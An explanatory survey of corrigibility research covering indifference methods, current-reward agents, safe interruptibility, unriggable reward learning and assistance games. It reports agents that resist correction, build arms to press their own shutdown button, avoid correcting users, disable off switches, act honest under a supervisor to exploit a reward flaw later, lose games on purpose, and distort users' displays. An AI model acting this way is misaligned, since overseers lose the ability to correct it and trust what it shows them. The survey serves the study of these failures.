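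Readers of *Proper value learning through indifference* also worried that an agent indifferent to changes in its utility would have no reason to prevent sabotage or accidents. One reader imagined an agent that is short of memory and replaces its utility function with a more compressible one. Armstrong answered that the agent is indifferent only to changes that arrive by a specified route, such as certain conversations with certain people, and that it will resist all others. This solves the memory problem if the designers specify the route well, but it doesn't stop an intruder who gains control of the route itself. The agent receives the same compensation for a forged revision as for a genuine one, so it has no reason to spend resources securing the route.

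### Bad news and the button

Indifference was supposed to stop the agent from manipulating its correction, but the formula of Soares and colleagues doesn't fully achieve this. The agent maximises the normal utility it expects *given that nobody presses the button*, and it can raise that expected utility by changing the circumstances in which someone presses it.

In their example, the agent is waiting for the result of a coin toss that will give it a normal utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so

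$$\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};\text{build the arm}]=10.$$

After tails, the agent shuts down and receives compensation as though the coin had landed heads. It therefore values the arm at 10 and builds it. The coin is no more likely to land heads, but the agent now shuts itself down half the time.

Under Theorem 4, the agent won't give up any of this conditional expectation to change the chance of a press. Building the arm is consistent with the theorem because it raises the expectation. By the same logic, the agent would remove an arm that pressed the button after heads. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive behaviour after bad news, so that the programmers would press the button. If people tended to shut the agent down after news it considered very good, it would have an incentive to change that tendency.

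If the user can revise the assistant's goal instead of shutting it down, an assistant whose task is going badly would gain by provoking the user into giving it a different goal, which would be manipulating feedback.

Soares and colleagues thought that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might fix this flaw. A later design, called causal indifference, takes this approach. The 2010 method already avoids the flaw in the coin example, because it compares only worlds with the same history. After tails, the agent's compensation is 0, which is what it would have achieved after tails. The arm is then worth $0.5\times10+0.5\times0=5$, no more than watching.

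The timing of the calculation can cause other problems. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a deliberately naive version that sets the compensation for shutting down at whatever the agent expects once it reaches the state where people can press the button. The agent may still have an incentive to avoid that state, or to modify itself so that it has no button. This version also doesn't make the agent preserve shutdown behavior in its subagents.

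### Paying for any change of reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke put these methods into a general form. Suppose an agent has reward $R_0$ and follows policy $\pi_0$, and people change it to reward $R_1$ and policy $\pi_1$. At the moment of the change, the agent receives a corrective reward of

$$C=V(R_0\mid\pi_0)-V(R_1\mid\pi_1),$$

where $V$ is the agent's own estimate, at that moment, of the reward still to come. The first term pays it for the future it is giving up and the second cancels the future it is getting. The formula also covers interruptions, in which people override the policy and leave the reward as it was.

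Their reward-transition theorem considers an agent whose reward changes at a known time. Up to that time, its policy is optimal for $R_0$, as if $R_0$ would last, and afterwards its policy is optimal for $R_1$. The proof is again a cancellation. Before the change, the agent expects

$$V(R_1)+\big[V^*(R_0)-V(R_1)\big]=V^*(R_0),$$

with $V^*(R_0)$ standing for the best it could do from then on under $R_0$. Once the change has happened, $C$ is a fixed amount that no longer affects any choice, and only $R_1$ is left to maximise.

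A robot working at a concert illustrates this. At the door, it gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later it serves at the bar. Half the visitors are old enough, and the robot's impression of a visitor's age is right two times in three. It loses 1 if it asks for identification. A human also checks one visitor in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if it misjudged that visitor's age. At the bar, it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each one it serves to someone without a wristband.

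Left to maximise the total, the robot gives everyone a wristband, because that is worth 0.99 per visitor. Giving wristbands only to those who look old enough is worth about 0.50. With a corrective reward between the two jobs, future sales no longer count at the door. Giving everyone a wristband now costs 1/200 per visitor in expected penalties, and going by appearances costs 1/300, so the robot goes by appearances. At the bar, it still serves whoever has a wristband. (The paper also offers cures of a different kind, among them a reward based on what would have happened under a default policy.)

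The correction works very well here because the robot's only way to prepare for the second job is a form of cheating. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't discuss honest preparation, but the correction cancels the incentive for that too. The robot at the door wouldn't give up even 0.0001 reward to prevent a breakdown at the bar.

### Keeping the correction term

All of this depends on $C$ staying in the agent's objective. Armstrong warned in 2010 that a self-improving AI might not keep the adjustment to its utility function. It seemed evident to him that the AI normally would, but he said this was "not automatically true". Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that their corrected reward isn't stable, because an agent that deleted $C$ would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. The agent therefore has no more reason to protect $C$ than to protect the button. If $C$ disappeared before the robot started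 work, the robot would go back to giving everyone a wristband.

Their remedy is to leave the cancellation slightly incomplete. For a small $\epsilon>0$, the corrective reward becomes

$$C=V^*(R_0)-(1-\epsilon)\,V(R_1).$$

They expect this to make $C$ more stable, and the agent likely still behaves as the theorem describes. They don't work out its other effects, but one follows from a short calculation. Before the reward changes, the agent now expects $V^*(R_0)+\epsilon V(R_1)$, so it cares a little about its future under the new reward.

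If the change of reward is certain in the earlier example, with its gain of 0.01 and loss of 1,000, then with $\epsilon=0.001$ the loss counts as 1 and the agent keeps its machines correctable. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, the loss counts as 0.001 and the agent takes the 0.01. A larger $\epsilon$ strengthens the agent's incentive to protect the channel, but also its incentive to steer it. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the agent would gain 0.002 by getting its user to choose a new reward worth 3 to it instead of one worth 1. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead breaks the agent's indifference with a small constant bonus for accepting updates, though it still does not strictly discourage preventing updates in ways that lose the agent nothing.

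Armstrong never intended indifference to make an AI want to learn. In *Proper value learning through indifference*, he chose it because an AI with a strong desire to improve its values might pursue it by dangerous means. He thought it safer to make the AI indifferent first, then add any positive desire to learn through a separate module of adjustable strength. The 2015 paper doesn't specify this module and concedes that adding it would destroy the balance, but argues that designers could at least estimate its effect precisely. Two years later, Armstrong and O'Rourke ended by hoping that research would move beyond indifference to agents that actively help the people guiding them towards better rewards.

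## Judging the future by the current reward

Compensation gives an agent extra reward to make up for losing its current reward function. This is unnecessary if the agent judges the whole future by the reward function it has now. Such a current-reward agent gains nothing from getting a function that gives higher rewards later, because it doesn't use that function to compare plans now.

### Scoring with today's parameters

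The idea may go back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. In *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), the program searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would bring more utility than leaving the code as it is, and makes the rewrite only once it has the proof. It can even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better as judged by the old function. A function that gave every outcome the maximum score would normally fail this test, because a program that adopted it would stop working for the things the old function rewards.

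Everitt and colleagues apply the same rule to reinforcement learning. Let $R(S_t;\Theta)$ be the reward that the parameters $\Theta$ assign to the state at step $t$. At step $k$, a standard agent and a current-reward agent maximise the expected values of these two sums:

$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current-reward: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The two agents' objectives differ only in the subscript of $\Theta$. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a standard agent steps on the diamond tile so that both objects earn reward. A current-reward agent whose parameters start at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds values delivering one of each at 1 − 1 = 0, whatever the parameters will be by then, and a rock alone at 1, so it has no reason to step on the tile.

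The agent repeats this calculation at every step with the parameters it has at that step, so if they change, its aim changes too. It may push rocks into the goal area and later push them out again to make room for diamonds, which is called time-inconsistent behaviour. The formula determines how the agent judges future states, but which states it expects depends on what it assumes about its own later choices.

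### An agent that foresees its change of aim

Everitt and colleagues call an agent TI-considering (TI stands for time-inconsistency) if it predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has then. The agent plans backwards from its last decision, first working out what it would do there in every possible state and under every possible setting of the reward parameters. It then moves back one step, takes those later choices as given, and finds the action with the best results according to the parameters at that step. It repeats this until it reaches the present.

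The later parameters now matter to the agent after all, through the path

$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R(S_3;\Theta_1).$$

The present action $A_1$ affects the next parameters, which guide the next action $A_2$, but the agent judges the result by its current parameters. In the grid, an agent that visits the user will go on to deliver the diamond and keep the rocks out, an outcome it currently values at −1 per step. If it walks around the user, it will deliver rocks, each worth 1 per step. It therefore avoids the user, keeps off the parameter tiles and gathers rocks.

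Claim 2 of Everitt and colleagues generalises this. Under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. "Preserve" is slightly loose here, because the agent only needs its later policy to be one of the best by its current reward function. It would therefore accept a change that only broke ties between policies its current function ranks equally.

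Unlike the compensated agents, this agent has a motive to prevent a fault or an intruder from flipping one of its parameters. But it would try equally hard to prevent a correction by the user, because that would also replace $\Theta_1$ and make its later actions worse as judged by $\Theta_1$. If a correction does get through, the agent will protect the corrected function just as firmly. The design therefore suits people who are confident that they have the reward right.

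### An agent that ignores its change of aim

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will choose all its later actions using its present parameters, although it will actually use whatever parameters it has by then. Planning is simpler because the agent doesn't need to predict its future parameters. For each policy, it predicts the states that would follow, adds up their rewards using its present parameters, and picks the policy with the highest total.

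In the agent's plan, $\Theta_2$ no longer affects $A_2$, so no path runs from an action through the later parameters to the reward. By Claim 3, the agent therefore has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. It behaves much like the agent in Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward-transition theorem, which acts as if its first reward will last and then switches to the second. Unlike that agent, it receives no corrective payment, so it has no payment term to lose.

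In the grid, this agent neither avoids the user nor changes the parameter tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended. But this result depends on where the user is. The agent sets out to gather rocks. A wall blocks its way to the right and the user is directly below it, so the shortest route crosses the user tile, and the user corrects the agent on the way. Any other route is two steps longer.

The following variant, which is not in the paper, moves the user. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the agent needs 6 of them to deliver either a rock or the diamond, which leaves 14 steps of reward. The user is now one step off the route, so a visit adds two steps. The agent compares its options by its present parameters:

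- If it goes straight for a rock, it expects 14.
- If it visits the user first, it expects 12, because it plans as if it will still deliver a rock afterwards.

The agent doesn't visit the user, and its 14 steps with a rock in the goal area earn an intended reward of −14. If it had visited, it would have delivered the diamond and earned +12. Skipping the visit gains the agent 2 by its own count but lowers the intended reward by 26. It would have skipped the visit even if the detour had lowered its own count only slightly.

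Nor does the agent take care of its parameters. If the rock tile were on the shortest route, the agent would step on it, both parameters would then be −1, and the agent would stop gathering anything. The two versions compare as follows:

| Layout | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| User on the shortest route | Walks around the user and gathers rocks | Meets the user and gathers diamonds |
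| User one step off the route | Gathers rocks | Gathers rocks |
| Rock tile on the shortest route | Walks around the tile and gathers rocks | Steps on the tile and gathers nothing |

Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the versions depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that it lets the user change it. Designers would usually like both. They would also like the agent to ask which function is right, and neither version has any reason to, because neither treats its present function as a guess. (Everitt and colleagues also suggest combining the TI-ignoring version with an agent that learns an unknown reward.)

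### Three assumptions

The claims hold only if the reward function does nothing except guide the agent. Everitt and colleagues split this condition into three assumptions, each removing some arrows from the diagram.

Both claims assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can read the reward function. For example, an agent that deals with other programs might change its reward function to show them that it will cooperate.

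A reward function is *uninformative* if it carries no information about how the world will develop. If a user who notices a changed parameter reacts in a way that gives the agent useful information, a TI-considering agent might change the parameter to see the reaction. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will never look at its later parameters, so Claim 3 doesn't need to assume that the reward function is uninformative.

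A reward function is *state-based* if the reward for a future step depends only on the state at that step, and not on which reward function the agent has by then. Both claims also assume that the reward function is state-based. Everitt and colleagues give no example of a failure without this assumption, but one is easy to construct. Suppose designers want the agent to welcome updates, so they add a bonus for every step on which its reward function has a higher version number than it had at the start. The agent's current reward function then rewards it for changing its later ones, and it can get the bonus by installing an update that it wrote itself.

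These conditions may not hold fully in practice. Everitt and colleagues recommend judging case by case how badly they fail and what follows.

### Interruptions and learning rules

The agents above plan with an explicit model of the future. Many reinforcement learners have no such model and learn by trial and error, but their learning rules still depend on an assumption about their later behaviour. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines what this means for a robot that people sometimes interrupt. The robot earns 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes in the warehouse. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. This reduces the average reward for carrying to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although nobody meant to change its task.

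Orseau and Armstrong represent an interruption as a policy that temporarily takes over the agent's actions. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually chooses the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Each interruption takes effect only with some probability, because an agent that people always stopped in the same place could never learn what lies beyond it. This probability may rise towards 1.

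Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning updates its estimate as if the best action will come next, while Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next. If an interruption forces an action that earns little, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the step that led to it.

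Orseau and Armstrong give an example with $\gamma=0.5$. The agent can stay in a state that gives a reward of 0.9 per step, for a total value of 1.8, or take a route through another state that gives 1 per step, for a total of 2. People interrupt it only in the other state, and the action they force on it gives no reward. If at least half of the interruptions take effect, the route is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to take the route.

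Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The modified update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some variants of Sarsa naturally TI-considering.

Safe interruptibility has a drawback when interruptions are predictable. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that people interrupt for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. People would want it to accept the interruption and plan its work so that the interruption does little harm. An agent that acts as if no interruption were coming can't plan this way, and Orseau and Armstrong think this case may need a completely different solution.

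### Off switches and whisky

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained four algorithms in small worlds where something can override the agent's chosen action. The algorithms were Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy. Virtual Sarsa updates using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, like the repaired Sarsa above, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken. The evolution strategy tries out whole policies and evaluates them only by their total reward.

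In one world, the agent chooses whether to do a task for real or in a simulation. In either place, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns a reward of 2 for real and 0 in the simulation, and exploiting the flaw adds 1. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

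Langlois and Everitt ran each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and each algorithm's runs all reached the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs and a rule that, 10% of the time, sends the agent to the place it didn't choose.

| Algorithm | Chosen place | In the simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
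| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose real work and was always honest would average 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa began with that behaviour because of the order in which they broke ties, then learned to do much worse. Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid the supervisor. The evolution strategy learned to look honest in the simulation so it could exploit the flaw for real. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four, despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

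Two other worlds came from an earlier set of safety tests. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables its off switch. In the other, the agent's path contains whisky. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky.

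The number and length of these runs are unclear, because Langlois and Everitt give both 10 and 15 as the number of runs, and both 10 million and 100 million as the number of steps. Virtual Sarsa was also unstable in the off-switch world, where individual runs moved back and forth between strategies.

No algorithm behaved well in both worlds, because each one responded to the whisky's overrides as it did to the supervisor's. Designers can separate the two kinds of override if they know about them in advance. If the agent records the action it chose rather than the one carried out, it treats the effects of whisky as part of its environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. This works only if the override depends only on what the agent would do in its present state, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who runs the agent's policy in a simulation.

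### Screening new experience

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) ran a later test with neural networks in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Like the TI-considering agent, their agent foresees how its aims would change, and it checks new experience before learning from it. When a reward differs enough from its reward model's prediction, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores the behaviour of both copies by its current reward estimates, and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

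The experiments tested screening in four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, with ten runs of each. In the version of rocks and diamonds used, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Ordinary learners exploited such flaws, while screened ones performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Screening made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the robot-control tasks. It was not always necessary, because an agent that froze its reward model after initial training did as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. That agent failed badly where the frozen model contained errors.

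The agent needs initial training on data that contains no exploits. In one gridworld, 300 steps of this training were enough for every run to avoid the exploit, but without any, the agent did no better than an ordinary learner. The experiments therefore test whether an agent can protect a good reward function, not whether it will accept a correction to a bad one. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences. In the original grid, where the agent begins by valuing rocks, a lesson from the user would produce a copy of the agent that delivers diamonds. The agent would give that copy a lower score, based on its present estimates, and discard the lesson.

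## Learning a fixed reward that the agent cannot influence

To get an agent to ask which reward is right, designers can have it treat the right reward as an unknown fact and what people tell it as evidence about that fact, as some of Armstrong's commenters suggested. Whether this also stops the agent from steering the answers depends on its learning rule. Earlier sections used two properties of such rules loosely, and both now need exact definitions.

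### Unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues define a history $h_n$ as the list of an agent's $n$ actions and the observation that followed each one. A learning process $\rho$ gives, for each complete history, the probability $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$ that $R$ is the reward function to maximise. An environment $\mu$ fixes how likely each observation is after each action, and the prior $\xi$ is the agent's initial probability for each environment.

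The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a rule $\eta$ that matches reward functions to environments, without regard to what the agent does, such that

$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi).$$

The history appears only in the last factor. It helps the agent work out which environment it is in, and that environment determines the reward.

The other property concerns averages. Let $e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$ be the average of the reward functions that are still possible after $h_n$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, for every partial history $h_m$, the sum

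$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. An uninfluenceable process always passes this test. Its average reward function depends only on how probable each environment is after $h_m$, and the agent's later policy has no effect on that.

### A child asks for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who is choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the child adopts the reward function $R_B$, which will be worth 10. If it is "doctor", the child adopts $R_D$, which will be worth only 1 because medicine is the harder career. The learning rule stays the same throughout, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents:

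| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

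If the parents agree, the world has already settled which career is right, and asking either of them reveals it.

If all four combinations are equally likely, neither parent is a better choice on average, but no rule $\eta$ can describe what the child is learning. In one of the four environments, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child there becomes certain of $R_B$ after asking the mother but certain of $R_D$ after asking the father, so $\eta$ would have to make both the right reward in the same environment, which is impossible.

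A child who knows that the parents will disagree chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because her answer leads to a reward of 9 and the father's would lead to only 1. The penalty makes asking her worse under both reward functions, and they prove that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions. *Learning and manipulating learning* concludes that calling a process "learning" doesn't give it the properties people expect of learning, just as naming a symbol "happiness" in early AI programs didn't define happiness.

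### Why the average cannot drift

When a process is unriggable, its average reward function has a definite value even partway through a history, because that value doesn't depend on what the agent does next. Suppose the agent has history $h_m$, takes any action $a$ and then makes an observation $o$. The average over everything that could follow is still the same, so

$$\sum_o P(o\mid h_m a,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_m a o)=e_\rho(h_m).$$

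A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's fortune when all the bets are fair. The child who thinks all four combinations equally likely starts with an average reward of 5.5 and moves to 10 or 1 with equal probability, whichever parent answers. For the child who knows the parents will disagree, no single starting value works, because it would have to be 10 if the child planned to ask the mother and 1 if the child planned to ask the father.

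Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule are also martingales. *Probabilities weights sums pretty much the same for reward* adds that once an agent will learn nothing more about which reward function is right, only the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions matters to it. An even chance of $R_B$ or $R_D$ is then equivalent to the single function $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$.

This equivalence makes a partial converse possible. Theorem 4 of Armstrong and colleagues shows that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, though the counterpart may need a larger set of possible environments. Both give the same probabilities for observations and the same average reward function after every history, so an agent behaves identically under either. For the child who thinks all four combinations equally likely, the counterpart is:

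| What the parents would say | Right reward function | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" | $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ | 14.5 |
| One "banker", one "doctor" | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | 5.5 |
| Both "doctor" | $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$ | −3.5 |

After one parent says "banker", the other is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", so the average value is $(14.5+5.5)/2=10$, as before. The child is now learning a fact that it can't change. The fact is odd, though, because if both parents would say "banker", success as a doctor counts against the child, even though neither parent recommended penalizing it.

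### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can still manipulate the learning process when it cannot change the average reward function. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours. Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable.

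The agent makes the swap because losing a game deliberately is far easier than winning one. If it would normally earn 0.6 per game on average, it can now earn nearly 1 by playing as badly as possible. The swap leaves the average over both results of the toss unchanged, but it reverses which reward the agent will pursue for each result.

An earlier post, *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough*, lists less innocent ways to do this. An agent that learns its values by questioning people could build a robot that rewires them at random to give one answer or the other. It could also build one that works out what they are going to say and rewires them to say the opposite. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, neither robot changes the average. (The reversal needs those even odds. With a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the chess player's swap would change the probability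 of the first reward function from 0.6 to 0.4, and the process would be riggable.)

Requiring the process to be uninfluenceable rules out the swap if designers also specify that the coin alone determines the right reward. The formal property is not enough by itself, because Theorem 4 also applies to the chess player. Armstrong and colleagues don't work this case out, but their construction gives an uninfluenceable counterpart in which the coin has separate results for swapping and not swapping, and the right reward depends on both. An agent with this counterpart still swaps and still tries to lose. The designers therefore have to choose which fact settles the reward, and the definition doesn't establish whether their choice is sensible.

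### Treating feedback as evidence

The obvious fact to choose is what the user wants. Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning. The intended reward has parameters $\Theta_*$ that never change and that the agent never sees. The designers supply a prior over $\Theta_*$ and a likelihood, which is the probability of each possible message from the user given $\Theta_*$, the state and the agent's latest action. The agent then evaluates each policy in three steps:

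1. It predicts the states and messages that would follow.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to work out what it would believe about $\Theta_*$ after receiving those messages.
3. It scores the predicted states by that later belief.

The agent gains nothing by forging feedback, because the likelihood takes its action into account. If the agent makes the user say "rocks" regardless of what the user wants, the message is equally likely under every hypothesis, so the agent's belief does not change.

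It is tempting to simplify the calculation by scoring every plan with the agent's present best guess. Everitt and colleagues warn that this produces a TI-ignoring agent, which has no reason to ask anything. The grid in which the user stands one step off the route shows the difference. Going straight for a rock or the diamond leaves 14 steps of reward there, and visiting the user first leaves 12. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the user wants rocks and otherwise expects diamonds to be right:

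- Going straight for a rock is worth $14\times(0.9-0.1)=11.2$.
- Visiting the user and then delivering whatever the user wants is worth 12.
- Scored by the present guess, the same visit is worth only $12\times0.8=9.6$.

Unlike the simplified agent, the direct learner visits the user. In the original grid, where the user is next to the starting place, Everitt and colleagues find that a direct learner goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's update is trustworthy. It would not revise its estimate based on information from an untrustworthy source.

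Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework in the dispute over the home-and-office robot, is direct learning with the person as a second player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot. The reward parameters $\theta$ are drawn at random before play begins. Only the human sees them, but both players know the probability distribution they came from. At each step, both players act, see what the other did and receive the same reward.

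The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the designers don't have to program teaching or learning as a goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1-\theta$ each. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose $\theta=0.52$ and all values of $\theta$ were equally likely at the start. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that paperclips are worth more and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1 in total, a robot that takes this as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are worth 0.04 less,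 but the robot's are worth 3.2 more. This works only if the robot expects the human to teach it, because an efficient human working alone would make one of each only if the two items had exactly equal value.

### What the agent wants from its user

Claim 4 of Everitt and colleagues is that, under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal any direct learning agent can have for the user's messages is to make them more informative about the intended reward. As with the step count from a fitness tracker, every path from a message to the reward passes through the agent's later actions, so a message can help only by giving the agent information.

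The assumptions adapt those for current-reward agents:

- The messages are *private*, meaning that they affect the world only through what the agent does. A customer's public review would break this assumption if it attracted more customers, since the agent might then want praise for its own sake.
- The messages are *uninformative* about how the world will develop. If a user's answers also showed when the user planned to leave the room, the agent might ask questions for that reason.
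- The reward doesn't depend on the messages themselves. Cursor's code-completion tool breaks this assumption outright, because a programmer's acceptance is its reward.

If the assumptions hold and the likelihood is right, the agent has no incentive to steer the feedback, and it has a reason to ask questions, repair the channel and not avoid the user. The strength of that reason depends on how much the agent expects to gain from what it learns. In the grid with the user one step off the route, an agent that thinks rocks and diamonds are equally likely expects a reward of 0 if it goes straight for either and 12 if it asks, so it would give up nearly 12 to clear a blocked path to the user. If it is 90% sure of rocks, it would give up at most 0.8. Once it is more than 13/14 (about 93%) sure, it doesn't make the two-step detour to ask, even when the path is clear.

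Once a trustworthy user has answered the agent's question about a fixed reward, the agent has nothing left to learn about it. The agent then has no reason to preserve the feedback channel, and would dismantle it for a small gain elsewhere. This falls far short of the corrigibility that Soares and colleagues called for.

Much the same is true of successors. Claim 4 does not require them to be correctable. Unlike a compensated agent, a direct learner would pay a little extra for heavy machinery that obeys a stop order, but only while it thought the order might prevent a serious loss. It would not pay extra if it were sure enough of its goal.

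Everitt and colleagues note that while the agent is uncertain about its reward function, it can plan for several possible ones at once, which may make it more careful about side effects. Such an agent also has a reason to keep its user informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, the user does best to do nothing. With one, the user runs the experiment only when it will succeed, and the expected value rises from 0 to 0.5. An assistant that shares the user's reward therefore turns logging on and reveals its own failures, unlike the model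 that learned to report imaginary ticket bookings.

### Pressing people for answers

Claim 4 places no limit on how the agent makes feedback more informative. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. They add that uninfluenceable learning stops an agent from intentionally changing which reward it infers, but doesn't stop it from speeding up its learning by undesirable means.

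One answer is that people prefer not to be interrogated, so an agent trying to satisfy their preferences should hold back. This works if the agent's prior gives enough weight to reward functions that include that preference. The agent in the grid considers only hypotheses about rocks and diamonds, so it would value the user's answer at up to 12 and give no weight to the user's comfort.

Emmons and colleagues show that a milder version of the problem can arise even if the assistant has exactly the user's reward. A user is choosing between two computers on a cluster. The user cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the processor's brand. The assistant doesn't know these preferences and will later have to choose a computer for the user. If both of today's computers are the ordinary type, the user's choice reveals only a brand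 preference. So the assistant alters the display so that one looks like a graphics machine, and watches which one the user picks.

The user could avoid this by agreeing on a code with the assistant, such as picking the first computer to signal a preference for graphics machines. Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible. They prove that in some games, under every optimal pair of strategies, either the user doesn't simply pick the best option on offer or the assistant distorts what the user sees. Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't help, because the user has the missing information. If both can send messages, there is always an optimal pair of strategies without distortion.

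That result suggests that making it easy for people to say what they want would help. But the theorem assumes that sending messages takes no effort. Emmons and colleagues are concerned with assistants that make many decisions. Asking each time would burden the user, and the distorted display might still save some of that trouble.

### What the designers have to supply

A direct learner depends heavily on its prior and likelihood, and it can't learn the likelihood from experience because it never observes the true reward. Suppose one user wants diamonds and says so, while another wants rocks but always says the opposite. Both send the same messages, so the agent can't use the messages to determine which user it has. The designers must therefore decide in advance how people's words relate to their wishes.

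Everitt and colleagues report a suggestion by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to assume that the user acts more or less rationally in pursuit of the intended task. They object that this assumption doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with, since corrupted messages need not look rational. An agent with a poor likelihood may also dismiss a correction it should have accepted.

The largest test of how much the model of the user matters is *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trained an assistant to help a player build a house in a version of Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. There were more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. The assistant trained with simulated players whose goals the researchers had set, so it could learn to predict a goal from a player's actions. With real players,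 it relied on the simulated ones having been realistic.

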